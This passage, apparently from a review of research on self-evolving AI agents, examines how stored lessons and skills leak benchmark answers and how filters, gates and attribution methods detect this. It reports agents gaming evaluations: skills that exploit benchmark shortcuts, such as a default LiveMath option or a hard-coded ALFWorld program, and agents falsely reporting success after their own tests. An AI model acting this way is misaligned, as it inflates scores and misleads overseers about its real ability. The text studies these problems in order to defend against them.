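Schröder's results also show that strict filtering can discard many successful repairs. In 370 attempts by a 27-billion-parameter model, 152 repairs passed the hidden tests, and the audit removed 52 of these, about a third. The audit also rejects any attempt that names a path outside its working folder, even if the path does not exist or the system blocked access. The published totals do not separate these cases from cases of copied text, so we can't tell in how many of the 52 the model had seen anything hidden.

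A short lesson can match a test answer by chance, so a match doesn't prove that a model copied the answer. In one of Schröder's earlier experiments, models that wrote their own practice programs reproduced four exam programs exactly, although the learning system never read the exam. Short programs built around standard functions can turn out identical by chance.

An overlap score allows some shared wording and rejects a text only above a threshold. Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, use one in a system that learns advice for writing better prompts. During learning, a model reads a vague question and its reference answer and writes a fuller prompt, which another model then tries to solve. The score checks how much of the answer has ended up in the prompt:

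λ = |(P ∩ A) \ Q| / |A \ Q|

P, A and Q are the sets of short character sequences in the prompt, the reference answer and the original question. Removing Q avoids penalizing the prompt for repeating the question. If λ exceeds the threshold, the system discards the prompt and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. If every attempt fails, it uses the original question.

The VAT lessons show a weakness of this score. For simplicity, this example counts whole words instead of character sequences. The reference explanation has ten distinct words that are not in the question. The direct leak contains one of them ("20%"), so its score is 0.1. The paraphrase contains none and scores 0. The VAT rule contains four ("the", "is", "so" and "20%") and scores 0.4. Any threshold strict enough to reject the direct leak would also reject the legitimate rule.

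Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the score stays low when a prompt rephrases the answer or gives only the conclusion of a long explanation. They therefore instruct the prompt writer not to copy or rephrase the answer, and reject prompts with phrases such as "The final answer is". A list of such phrases could catch both leaked VAT lessons if it included "answer" followed by a value, but a writer could evade the list by storing "Invoice 1187 is taxed at one-fifth".

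### Filters that look for meaning

A language model can recognize that "one-fifth" and "20%" mean the same thing, so a developer can use one as a filter. The developer gives the model the question, the gold solution and the lesson, and asks whether the lesson leaks the answer. The wording of this request can change the verdict. A careful judge could reasonably reject all three VAT lessons if asked whether each contains the answer, but could reject only the two leaks and keep the rule if asked whether each would help with a different invoice. A real model may decide otherwise, and it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the lesson.

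Even a low leak rate per lesson adds up over many lessons. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write up to ten hints for a hard mathematics problem, which a larger model then tried to solve. A check flagged 0.44% of the hints as containing the correct answer, but 3% of the problems had at least one flagged hint.

In the same study, the hints raised the share of held-out problems that the larger model solved at least once in 128 attempts from 19.0% to 39.2%. Labiad and colleagues conclude that leaked answers cannot explain the gain. Leaked answers could account for at most about three of the 20 percentage points if the flagged share was similar on the held-out problems and the check caught nearly every leak. But the check might not count a hint as containing the answer if it gave away every step except the last.

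Problem-specific help isn't always leakage. When Labiad and colleagues paired each problem with hints written for a different one, the larger model solved 23.9% of the problems, so most of the gain depended on having the right hints. Hints meant for one problem can be that specific, but lessons stored in memory need to work on other problems.

Another filter runs the benchmark's scorer on the lesson's text as though it were the solver's answer. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used this test to find memories that contained the answer to a later question. A memory counted only if the scorer accepted its text and accepted at most eight of the 865 to 1,024 memories available for that question. This limit excludes matches on answers so common that many unrelated memories contain them.

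A scorer can recognize some answers that an exact match would miss. For example, the scorers that Zhou and colleagues used accept decimal numbers within 1% of the gold solution and can treat 0.2 and 20% as equal. If a scorer looked for a matching number anywhere in the text of the VAT lessons, it would find a match in the direct leak and the VAT rule, but probably not in "one-fifth". If more than eight memories mentioned 20%, as might well happen with an agent that often handles tax, the rarity condition would let the direct leak through as well.

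Yang and colleagues then had a model answer questions with and without the memories. On a scale from 0 to 1, memories that passed the test raised scores by an average of 0.33 more on questions whose answers they contained than on comparable questions whose answers they did not. The test therefore finds useful text, but it also misses some. A model judge that never saw the gold solutions picked 32 memory-question pairs that the scorer-based test had not selected. With those memories, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 50.0%, while on comparison pairs it fell from 14.3% to 11.9%. The judge was the same model that answered the questions, so it may have picked pairs that it found easy.

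These memories were records of web pages that an agent had visited, and the system stored them without access to the later questions. None had leaked from feedback. The scorer can detect that a memory contains an answer, but not whether the agent found the answer through legitimate work or copied it from a gold solution.

### What each filter would catch

The expected results for the three VAT lessons are:

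| Filter | Direct leak | Paraphrase | VAT rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with "20%" | Caught | Missed | Wrongly rejected |
| 12-token match with the explanation | Missed | Missed | Kept |
| Overlap score, threshold 0.3 | Missed | Missed | Wrongly rejected |
| Model judge: does it contain the answer? | Caught | Caught | Wrongly rejected |
| Model judge: would it help with other invoices? | Caught | Caught | Kept |
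| Scorer, if few memories mention 20% | Caught | Missed | Wrongly rejected |
| Scorer, if many memories mention 20% | Missed | Missed | Kept |
| Search for "1187" | Caught | Caught | Kept |

The last row applies the ban on instance identifiers, which both SKILLREVISE and *SkillsBench* include. This filter takes the least work of any in the table, needs no gold solution and classifies all three lessons correctly. But a writer could easily evade it by replacing the number with "the invoice for the blue jackets", and the lesson would leak the same answer. The filter also has nothing to search for when a task has no distinctive name or number.

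### A domain fact or an answer

The VAT rule and the direct leak both contain "20%", so comparing them with the gold solution can't explain why only one is acceptable. They differ in when they apply. SKILLREVISE's guard against overfitted repairs checks whether a lesson would still be useful on a sibling task with different files or values. If the new task is an invoice for children's clothes, the VAT rule still leads to the right rate, but the direct leak doesn't help.

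A developer could also require the lesson writer to cite a source for any constant it stores, such as the task's documentation or a public reference. This rule would allow the standard VAT rate, which anyone can check in public guidance without seeing the task or its gold solution. It would exclude a threshold that appears only in a hidden test, even if the threshold has a plausible explanation.

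Some lessons pass one of these checks and fail the other. Hippo's shipping rule, for example, carried over to another task but came from gold solutions. The rule is useful to a business that counts spending this way, but it reveals part of the answer on a benchmark meant to test whether the solver can work out the convention. Whether to keep such a rule depends on what the developer wants the memory to do.

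The word-based filters often miss leaked answers and flag legitimate lessons, so a match is better treated as a reason to review a lesson than to delete it. The reviewer, a person or a model, can then check where the matched value came from and which other tasks need it. A developer with suitable spare tasks can also test the lesson on them.

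## Testing lessons before they are kept and limiting what later tasks read

Unlike a filter, which checks a lesson's text, a *gate* tests how the lesson affects the solver's results. The solver attempts the same tasks with and without the lesson, and the system keeps the lesson only if the results meet a set condition. The choice of tasks largely determines whether the gate stops a leaked answer.

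### Why the source task is a poor test

The most convenient test is to try a lesson on the task it came from. Like Wahi's rule for accepting edits, this test favors lessons that contain that task's answer.

*When Should Agents Remember?* shows what this test misses. An agent wrote a lesson after each task, and the researchers measured how each lesson changed the verifier's scores on four groups of cases. In the invented refund examples below, the solver reads a leaked lesson to check that refund totals come to $1,284.50, the correct figure for March.

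| Group | Contents | Refund example | Likely effect of the leaked lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source replay | The original task and slight variations with the same solution | March's refunds, in other words | Helps |
| Near transfer | Tasks that need the same method with different details | April's refunds | Doesn't help, and may mislead |
| Boundary contrast | Similar-looking tasks where the lesson should not apply | The number of refunds in March | May suggest a wrong figure |
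| Archived success | Tasks the agent has already solved | January's refunds | May spoil a correct answer |

For a lesson u and a group of cases C, the measured effect is

Δ(u) = average over x in C of [J(Θ ⊕ u, x) − J(Θ, x)]

Θ is the agent with its current memory, Θ ⊕ u is the same agent with lesson u added, and J is the average verifier score on case x. A useful lesson has a positive effect on near-transfer cases. A negative effect on either of the last two groups counts as harm.

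Many lessons helped on near-transfer cases but did harm on boundary cases, and broad lessons that stated no conditions did more harm than specific ones. The researchers then added lessons to memory one after another and compared three strategies: keeping everything, keeping only lessons that improved their source task, and keeping only lessons already known to help on near-transfer cases without harming the other groups. The last strategy shows what ideal selection could achieve, but a working agent could not use it because it relies on hindsight. Errors accumulated as the memory grew, especially when lessons were selected for improving their source task. One likely reason is that this test favors lessons that fit a single task closely. The study did not separate leaked answers from other lessons that were too broad.

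### Trying to make a lesson fail

The same study proposes a stricter gate, called Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE). The lesson writer must state when a lesson applies, what the solver should do, what result to expect and which verifier can check it. FGSE then adds the lesson temporarily and tests it on up to 40 cases:

- On 8 cases where the lesson should help, the average score must rise by at least 3 percentage points.
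- On 16 cases chosen to expose overreach, the lesson may fail at most 5% of the time. It fails a case if it lowers the score or does not produce the expected result.
- On 16 cases the agent already solves, the average loss may be at most 1 point.

If the failures share a recognizable condition, FGSE narrows the lesson once and tests it again. In one example, the solver had learned to edit an existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned rescheduling. The lesson raised the score by 10.4 points on the cases where it should help, but failed 3 of the 16 overreach cases, including requests to create a second event. FGSE limited the lesson to requests to change an event's time when exactly one event matches. The narrower lesson raised the score by 7.6 points and failed none of the overreach cases, so FGSE kept it.

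In one run, FGSE kept 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected another 101 that a gate measuring only gain would have kept. Those 101 lessons failed 22.8% of the overreach cases and lowered scores on solved tasks by an average of 4.9 points.

Removing the overreach cases raised the share of stored lessons that later did harm from 3.6% to 10.6% and lowered success on WebArena from 39.8% to 37.4%. Replacing the verifiers with a language model's judgment lowered success further, to 36.7%. The rise in harm is clearer than the drop in success, because results for the full system varied by about 1.2 points.

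With a limit of 5% and 16 cases, a single failure is enough to reject a lesson, but passing all 16 is limited evidence. A lesson with a true failure rate of 10% has a 19% chance of passing 16 cases in a row. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5% would take 59 consecutive passes. The study proves a guarantee for a version of the gate that allows for this uncertainty, but the gate in its experiments uses the raw rates.

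FGSE should stop many leaked answers, although the study did not test it on any. For example, a lesson that contains March's total won't help answer a question about April. But FGSE creates some of its test cases by altering the source task. If an alteration changes the wording but not the answer, a lesson containing the leaked answer will appear to carry over. FGSE gives preference to cases that differ from the source in wording, tool use or problem details, but these differences don't guarantee a different answer.

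The tests also take a lot of computation. Running 40 cases with and without a lesson takes up to 80 attempts, and FGSE may propose three lessons per task. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called Anchor that needs much less. Anchor compares how likely the model is to choose each action, with and without the lesson, at the decision the lesson came from. It does not carry out any of the actions. To pass, a lesson must make the original action more likely if that action was good. If the action was a mistake, the lesson must make it less likely or change the model's first choice.

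Most of the 2,785 candidate lessons that Yin and colleagues examined barely changed the model's preferences, so Anchor can discard many useless entries. With Qwen3.5-27B, Anchor solved 96.3% of held-out ALFWorld tasks, compared with 92.5% for the best competing system, and stored 41% fewer lessons than a version that kept everything. But it offers little protection against leakage because it tests a lesson only at the decision it came from. A stored answer could easily pass that test by pushing the model toward the right action.

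### Deleting a bad skill may not undo the harm

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Self-Evolution Backfires* that if a developer skips the gate and stores every lesson, deleting the harmful ones later comes too late, because the lesson writer reads the existing skills while writing new ones. A mistake in one skill can therefore pass into others and remain there after someone deletes the original.

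To test their gate, Verifier-as-Gatekeeper (VaG), researchers ran two versions of an agent for five rounds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. One version kept every new skill, and the other kept only those that passed the gate.

| Round | Skills, no gate | Solved, no gate | Skills, VaG | Solved, VaG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
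| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

After the fifth round, Shang and colleagues deleted eight skills they had identified as harmful from the larger collection. This recovered 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost since round 3, or two to three of the 150 attempts. When they also deleted the later skills derived from those eight, the total recovered rose to 6.7 points. A working system could rarely delete the derived skills, because skill libraries do not usually record which skills the writer had read before writing a new one.

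In one example, a faulty skill about conflicts in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, led to two more skills, about merging and rebasing. Both remained after the original was gone, and the agent still failed four of seven Git tasks. A leaked answer could spread in the same way if a later lesson repeated it in different words, though the experiment did not involve leaked answers.

Shang and colleagues' results support the claim that deleting individual skills recovers little, but not their broader conclusion that the harm is irreversible. A developer who had saved the collection from round 3 could restore it and get the earlier agent back, but would lose any good skills from rounds 4 and 5. Some of the loss may also have come from the size of the collection rather than from inherited mistakes, since 171 skills remained after the first deletion.

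VaG tests every skill before the solver or the lesson writer can read it:

1. A program checks that the skill has the required format.
2. The solver attempts 14 held-out tasks with and without the skill. The skill must not lower the success rate.
3. A language model looks for invented facts, unsafe advice and contradictions with existing skills.
4. The system builds the final set one skill at a time. It adds the skill that most improves the joint result on the 14 tasks, and stops when no skill improves it.

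Removing the comparison on held-out tasks hurt the result after five rounds the most, lowering it from 72% to 62%. Without the joint selection, the agent kept 58 skills and scored 64%, which suggests that skills can interfere with one another even when each seems harmless alone. Shang and colleagues say the replay on held-out tasks needs no language-model calls, but the solver is itself a language model. In a round with 35 new skills, trying each on 14 tasks takes 490 attempts, plus the comparison attempts without the skill.

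The 72% is a score on the tasks the skills came from, so it could include memorized answers. On 25 tasks that neither the lesson writer nor the gate had used, VaG's skills raised success from 32% to 44%, a difference of three tasks. Shang and colleagues report no score for the ungated skills on those 25 tasks, but they do compare the two sets on 200 tasks that ask for a single command. On these, an agent scored 57.5% with three handwritten skills, 65.5% with the ungated skills and 69.0% with VaG's skills. The ungated skills still helped on simpler tasks, even after their score had fallen on the tasks they came from.

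### Restoring the last good version

*Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes ZhuLong-SE, a system that writes Python scripts for electronic design automation (EDA), the software engineers use to design chips. The programming functions are poorly documented, and the hidden tests return only pass or fail. ZhuLong-SE keeps saved versions and controls both what the lesson writer stores and what the solver can read later.

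An agent may test its own script, see no error and report success even though the hidden tests fail. ZhuLong-SE first replaces the agent's report with the true verdict, before the lesson writer reads the trace. Otherwise, the lesson writer could store a failed solution as a verified one.

Liu, Tong and colleagues reran the lesson writer on traces from 24 failed tasks. When it relied on the agent's own reports, 12 of the 24 tasks produced at least one entry falsely marked as verified. The true verdict corrected the label without revealing a solution, because it was only a pass or fail.

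The system also treats two kinds of failure differently. If the last attempt ended in an error, the lesson writer studies that error. If the agent's own test passed but the hidden test failed, the agent had already fixed the errors in the trace, and treating them as unsolved added 17 unnecessary entries in the same experiment. Other rules remove a verified entry once at least two failures trace back to it and downgrade entries that go five rounds without confirmation. A single replay of old traces could not test the removal rule.

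After each round, the solver attempts the validation tasks, which are never used to produce lessons. If the validation score has fallen by more than five percentage points since the previous round, ZhuLong-SE restores the whole previous memory. Otherwise, it keeps the new memory.

Liu, Tong and colleagues divided 158 tasks into 98 for training, 20 for validation and 40 for testing, and put more of the difficult tasks in the test set. Each score is the average of five runs.

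| Memory | Entries | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 66.0% |
| Round 1 | 256 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Round 2 | 334 | 88.0% | 80.0% |
| Round 3, rejected | 386 | 80.0% | 75.5% |
| Written by an experienced engineer | – | – | 77.5% |

Round 3 lowered the validation score by eight points, so the system removed that round's 52 new entries and returned to the memory from round 2. The test score also fell, by 4.5 points, which Liu, Tong and colleagues take as confirmation that round 3 had overfitted. The drop is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the standard deviation between test runs was 3.1 points for round 2 and 6.7 for round 3. The 2.5-point lead over the engineer's advice is also small, equal to one test task.

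### Copying from a sibling task

Even a memory with accurate labels can contain a solution that fits a test task too closely. The following tasks and function names are invented. A *via* is a connection between two layers of a chip.

- Training task: In cell INV_3, place a via where the wires cross at (10, 20).
- Test task: In cell NAND_7, place a via where the wires cross at (35, 5).

Suppose the memory contains the training solution:

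```
cell = open_cell("INV_3", mode="edit")
via = find_via(cell, "M1_M2")
place_via(cell, via, make_point(10, 20))
save(cell)
```

The solver can pass the test task by changing the cell name and coordinates, without working out which functions it needs, their order or their values. Liu, Tong and colleagues call this *cross-split answer copying*, because a solution from the training set answers a task in another set.

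An engineer would be glad to reuse the code, so copying matters mainly when someone reads the test score as evidence that the agent has learned a general method. Keeping siblings in the same set, as Huang and colleagues did with their spreadsheets, would prevent most of this copying. Liu, Tong and colleagues kept individual tasks from appearing in two sets but describe no step for keeping siblings together. They rely instead on limiting what the solver reads:

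- For a stored solution, the solver sees only the names of the functions. In the example, these would be `open_cell`, `find_via`, `make_point`, `place_via` and `save`, without their order or the values passed to them.
- The system removes identifying details from task descriptions, both when it stores a lesson and when it searches for one. Both example tasks might become "place a via where two wires cross".
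- The search compares the new problem with earlier problems, and not with the text of their solutions.
- Warnings about past mistakes stay hidden until the solver meets a matching error.

The function names still reveal part of the answer, as Hippo's rule about shipping does. When documentation is poor, finding the right functions may be much of the work.

Liu, Tong and colleagues kept the memory from round 2 and changed one of these measures at a time:

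| Change | Validation score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | – |
| Show warnings from the start | 80.0% | −8.0 |
| Leave task details in descriptions | 81.7% | −6.3 |
| Show full sequences of function calls | 83.3% | −4.7 |
| Search by solution instead of problem | 88.0% | 0 |

These figures measure how well the solver performed, not how often it copied. If copying had been raising the score, full call sequences should have made copying easier and the score higher, but the score fell. Liu, Tong and colleagues suggest that full sequences were too specific and misled the solver, and that leaving details in the descriptions made the search less accurate. Both explanations are reasons to prefer the restricted memory, but neither shows that it prevented leakage.

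Copying could have been measured by comparing stored solutions with the solver's scripts, or by checking whether full sequences helped more on tasks with a closely related task in training than on other tasks. An average over all 20 tasks could hide copying on a few of them.

Liu, Tong and colleagues say they ran each condition five times, which would make 100 attempts and give whole percentages. But the table includes scores of 81.7% and 83.3%, which fit 49 and 50 passes out of 60 attempts, or three runs. If there were only three runs, those two conditions differ by one pass.

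### What EvolveMem reports

*EvolveMem* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does not report answers being copied between training and test questions, although Liu, Tong and colleagues later cited it as a recent observation of such copying. Its main experiment has no separate training and test questions, so an answer could not pass from one set to the other.

EvolveMem answers questions about long conversations. It stores facts from the conversations and adjusts settings such as how many facts it retrieves and how it words its answers. After each round, a language model reads a log of every question, with the system's answer, the correct answer and the score, then proposes new settings. If the score drops by more than one point, the system returns to the best settings so far.

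Over seven rounds, the score on LoCoMo, a set of 1,986 questions, rose from 30.5% to 54.3%. Liu, Ye and colleagues tuned the settings on the same questions, so some of the gain may come from fitting the settings to them. One answer had the right facts but lost 6% of its score for leaving out the word "and" before the last item in a list. The next round added an instruction to include it. This instruction adapts the system to the wording of the answer key, although it contains no answers.

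EvolveMem, using the settings tuned on LoCoMo without further changes, scored 54.3% on a second benchmark, MemBench, slightly below the 57.1% of two older memory systems. The paper gives no MemBench score for EvolveMem's initial settings, so the result doesn't show whether tuning on LoCoMo helped there.

### How much 20 tasks can tell

ZhuLong-SE has 20 validation tasks, so in a single run each task is worth five points, and a tolerance of five points would allow only one more failure than in the previous round. Liu, Tong and colleagues averaged five runs, which made each attempt worth one point, so the gate's five-point tolerance allowed five more failures out of 100 attempts.

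SkillOpt's rule is stricter, because it keeps an edit only if the validation score rises. A tie means rejection.

Suppose the solver passes any validation attempt with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. The table shows how often each rule would accept a change, depending on how the change affects that probability:

| True effect of the change | Five-point tolerance, one run | Five-point tolerance, five runs | SkillOpt's rule, one run | SkillOpt's rule, five runs |
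|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 10 points | 94% | Over 99% | 75% | 97% |
| None | 72% | 83% | 42% | 46% |
| Lowers it by 10 points | 43% | 23% | 18% | 4% |

With one run, SkillOpt's rule would reject a quarter of the changes that raise the score by 10 points. The tolerance would keep nearly all of those changes, but it would also keep 43% of the changes that lower the score by 10 points. Repeating the validation tasks reduces both kinds of mistake. Real results usually vary less than this example assumes, because some tasks pass or fail almost every time. In ZhuLong-SE's validation runs, the standard deviation was between 2.7 and 8.2 points, compared with about nine in the example. The eight-point drop in round 3 was large relative to that variation, so performance on those 20 tasks probably did get worse.

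Leaked lessons often belong in the middle row, because an answer to one training task may have no effect on any validation task. A rule that tolerates small losses is meant to accept harmless changes, so further runs make it more likely to accept such a lesson. SkillOpt's rule would also accept it almost half the time by chance. If a validation task is a sibling of the training task, the leaked answer can raise the score and make both rules more likely to accept the lesson.

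Repeated runs also cannot make up for a narrow choice of tasks. If a lesson harms 5% of all tasks, a random sample of 20 validation tasks has a 36% chance of including none of the harmed tasks.

ZhuLong-SE also keeps or discards all the entries from a round together, so a leaked answer can survive because the other entries are good, and a good lesson can be lost with a bad round. It compares each round only with the one before, so it would accept three successive drops of five points, a total loss of 15 points.

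VaG tests skills individually, but on only 14 tasks. In its final selection, it runs each possible set of skills three times and adds the skill with the best result. Even if none of 15 candidates had any effect, at least one would appear to improve the score by chance about nine times out of ten.

### Accepting every round

EvoSkill v2 avoids these decisions by keeping the result of every round. In its spreadsheet run, keeping only the version with the best validation score would have discarded the final skills, even though they did better on held-out tasks.

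Shang and colleagues' ungated agent also kept every round, and it lost most of its gains. The two systems handle old skills differently, which may explain some of the contrast. The ungated agent only added skills, until it had 179. EvoSkill v2's lesson writer can revise its earlier work, so it can correct a mistake in the next round. But if a leaked answer helps on the training tasks, the feedback gives the writer no reason to remove it.

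## Measuring how much of a gain is leakage

A leaked answer that gets past every filter and gate raises the score on the tasks it fits, just as a good lesson would. To tell the two apart, researchers need tasks on which the answer cannot help. The basic test has three steps:

1. Stop the lesson writer and freeze the memory.
2. Run the solver with that memory on held-out tasks, in a clean environment that contains no files from the learning phase.
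3. Run the same solver on the same tasks with an empty memory, and subtract its score.

Without the freeze, the memory could store answers from the held-out tasks during the test. Leftover files could also contain a finished solution. Without the empty-memory run, nobody would know how many of the tasks the model could solve without memory.

### Frozen skills on new tasks

*EngramBench* (Tan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to long software projects. Its learning phase provides records of 30 projects, such as booking systems and payment ledgers, including mistakes and repairs. The 13 test projects call for the same engineering skills but share no business logic or programming interfaces with the first 30. A lesson writer turns the records into skill files, and the system stores a hash of them, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. The solver then works in a separate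 environment with only the skill files, the new project's requirements and some starter code. When the solver finishes, the system freezes its code and only then makes the hidden tests available, in another container.

So far, Tan and colleagues have run four of the 13 projects, three times with each of four sets of skills. GPT-5.5 was the solver. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Skills | Hidden tests passed, out of 519 | Average coding time |
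|---|---|---|
| None | 242 (46.6%) | 189 minutes |
| 20 skills from the full records | 266 (51.3%) | 84 minutes |
| 20 skills from records with key parts removed | 273 (52.6%) | 92 minutes |
| 3 basic interface skills | 251 (48.4%) | At least 191 minutes |

The full set of skills added 24 passes, but 20 of those came from a single project, so the gain in correctness is fragile. The time savings are much larger.

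The third row is harder to explain. Before writing those skills, the researchers removed about 70% of the text from the records, including important implementation, debugging and checking steps. The resulting skills did slightly better than the full set. Tan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the lessons matters more than the amount of history used to write them. But the model that wrote the skills may already have known most of this advice and needed little from the records. Testing skills written without any records would help decide between these explanations.

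SkillEvolBench includes that comparison. It has 30 families of six tasks, and the agent learns from three tasks in each family before the skills are frozen. The other three tasks test the skills in a broader request, in combination with other skills, and in the presence of a tempting shortcut that passes superficial checks. Lei and colleagues also rerun the learning tasks with the frozen skills, which shows how much the skills help on the tasks they came from. These are averages over ten models:

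| Memory | Learning tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 34.7% |
| Skills written before any attempt | – | 32.1% |
| Skills learned from attempts | 44.1% | 32.1% |
| Summaries of the attempts themselves | 48.2% | 37.6% |

Learned skills raised success by 4.0 percentage points on the learning tasks but lowered it by 2.6 points on the new tasks, so testing only the learning tasks would have shown an improvement. On the new tasks, learned skills did no better than skills written before any attempt.

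Learned skills lowered success most on the tasks with a shortcut, by an average of 5.3 points. Six models did worse, three did the same and one did better. Each model attempted only 30 of these tasks, so the results for individual models are imprecise. The skills may have stored shortcuts, but advice that was merely too specific could also produce this pattern.

Summaries of attempts helped on both groups of tasks. On the learning tasks, some of that help may be copying, because the summary describes an earlier attempt at the same task. Copying can't as easily explain the gain on the new tasks, which suggests that the lesson writers discarded useful details when they condensed attempts into skills.

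### Splitting a gain into three parts

A drop between learning tasks and new tasks shows that part of a gain was specific to the tasks already seen, but not what the memory contained. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, look for the cause by switching off suspicious parts of an improved agent and running it again. Their method covers the whole harness, including memory and skills, and requires four scores:

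- S(H₀), the score with the original harness
- S(H₀⁺), the score with the original harness and as much computation as the improved one uses
- S(H), the score with the improved harness
- S(H⁻), the score with the improved harness after someone has disabled its shortcuts

The total gain, S(H) − S(H₀), then splits into three parts:

Overfitting: O = S(H) − S(H⁻)

Added compute: T = S(H₀⁺) − S(H₀)

Remainder: G = S(H⁻) − S(H₀⁺)

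The second part is included because an improved harness may score higher simply because it calls the model more often. If it makes ten calls per task and the original makes one, the original also gets ten tries, and a majority vote or another rule combines them. One rule, pass@k, counts a task as solved if any of k tries succeeds. Pass@k can overstate how much of the gain comes from extra compute, because an agent in actual use would also have to identify which try was right.

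An analysis agent first tests whether the gain is statistically significant, and stops if it isn't. It then proposes a way to match the computation, and a person reviews the proposal. Next it looks for two kinds of overfitting in the harness and the traces. Direct shortcuts bypass the model's own work, for example with constant answers, lookup tables or a condition that recognizes one particular task. Benchmark-derived heuristics exploit how the benchmark's makers built the tasks, for example with a limit on patch size fitted to the training tasks. The agent disables each shortcut or heuristic it finds with the smallest possible change to the harness. After a second human review, it measures the score again.

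This finds only the shortcuts that the agent recognizes and can remove cleanly. O is therefore a lower bound on overfitting, and G is an upper bound on the improvement that might carry over to other tasks.

### One skill file, in points

In one of Ding and colleagues' cases, SkillOpt revised a skill for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on LiveMath, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about research-level mathematics. The revised skill raised the score on 35 training questions by 45.7 percentage points, or 16 more correct answers.

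In 21 of the 35 questions, one option is that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proven, and it is the right answer in all 21. Under the revised skill, the solver chooses this option by default and rejects it only if another option exactly matches the strongest known result.

With the shortcut disabled, most of the gain disappeared:

| Part of the gain | Share | Points | Questions |
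|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | 88% | 40.0 | 14 |
| Added compute | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Remainder | 12% | 5.7 | 2 |
| Total | 100% | 45.7 | 16 |

SkillOpt could change only the skill, not the number of model calls, so none of the gain came from extra compute. The two remaining questions are too few to show that the solver got better at mathematics.

The shortcut also works on the test questions. The same option appears in 53 of the 124, and it is right every time. A solver that did no mathematics, picked this option whenever it appeared, and got every other question wrong would score 60% on the training questions and 43% on the test questions.

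### Shares across 25 settings

Ding and colleagues analyzed 25 combinations of model, benchmark and learning system and found significant gains in 21. Across those 21, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and added compute for 14%, which leaves at most 32% for improvement that might generalize.

These averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Settings with a significant gain | Overfitting | Added compute | Remainder |
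|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (creative associations) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

Nearly all the overfitting came from ALFWorld and LiveMath. The 54% average would have been much lower with more software tasks and fewer household ones, so it isn't a typical rate for agent memory in general. The large remainder on SWE-bench Verified doesn't prove that the agent learned, because in two of the five settings there, the whole gain was counted as remainder, yet the improved agent did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

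Ding and colleagues' overfitting category also covers much more than answer leakage. The LiveMath rule is a shortcut that works wherever the same option appears, and it contains no question's answer. On ALFWorld, Meta-Harness, a system that rewrites the code around a model, produced a 503-line program with a table of likely places for 47 objects and fixed procedures, such as heating food in the microwave. The program never calls the model, yet it solved every training game and 93.3% of the held-out ones. Ding and colleagues attribute its entire gain to overfitting because it depends on the simulator's fixed wording and rules, though someone who needed an agent only for that simulator might reasonably call it a success.

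Some entries are harder to classify. The skill that SkillOpt wrote for ALFWorld includes an instruction to look for food on counters and tables before opening cabinets, with the note that "this is exactly how the lettuce task was lost". The advice is sensible in many kitchens, but it came from one failed task, and Ding and colleagues count it as overfitting.

A developer could use the same method to measure the effect of leaked answers alone by deleting only the entries that reveal a training task's answer, leaving the other shortcuts in place, and rerunning the training and held-out tasks. Ding and colleagues do not break down their 54% overfitting share this way, so the figure does not show how much of the overfitting came from stored answers.

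### Why validation scores did not prevent it

Ding and colleagues also used Meta-Harness, rather than SkillOpt, to check whether a validation set would have helped. They showed the lesson writer only the average validation score after each change, not individual results. They then compared the version that scored best in training with the version that scored best in validation.

Choosing by validation score raised the average held-out score by 8.0 points on ALFWorld, 8.5 on SWE-bench Verified, and only 0.8 on LiveMath, and slightly lowered it on CREATE. It helped in ten of the 16 settings and hurt in six. In 14 of the 16, the held-out gain was still smaller than the training gain.

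Some gap between training and held-out gains would remain even with a good validation set, so the 14 cases don't prove that validation failed. LiveMath is a clearer case of failure because its validation questions contain the same reliably correct option, so a version that exploits it also scores well in validation. For the same reason, SkillOpt's own validation check doesn't protect against this shortcut.

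### Changing the format of the tasks

A shortcut can appear in every task because the benchmark's makers prepared all the tasks the same way. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, call this a benchmark-wide shortcut. They give an example from OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents. In those files, a table begins on the next line of text after 95.2% of the statements about units, such as "in thousands of dollars". A harness can therefore find the unit by having the model look just above the table. Held-out questions use the same files, so testing on them can't expose this shortcut.

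The researchers' system, CHASE, changes the format and keeps the questions. After the lesson writer has improved the harness, a second coding agent, the Challenger, looks for a change that makes the improvement disappear. Zhu and colleagues measure the damage as the loss of gain:

Δ = [R(H) − R(H₀)] − [R′(H) − R′(H₀)]

R is the score in the benchmark's original format, and R′ is the score in the changed format. H₀ is the initial harness, and H is the improved one. The formula compares gains rather than scores because a new format may make the tasks harder for both harnesses.

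Results on Syn-Ledger, an artificial accounting benchmark with planted shortcuts, show why this matters. When the researchers removed the shortcuts, the initial harness's score fell 66.7 points, from 81.9% to 15.2%. The harness produced by HarnessEvolve, a competing system that already checks changes on held-out tasks, fell about 75 points, from 93.6% to 18.3%. Most of that drop would have happened without any learning. HarnessEvolve's gain over the initial harness shrank from 11.7 points to 3.0, so its changes account for 8.7 points of the drop.

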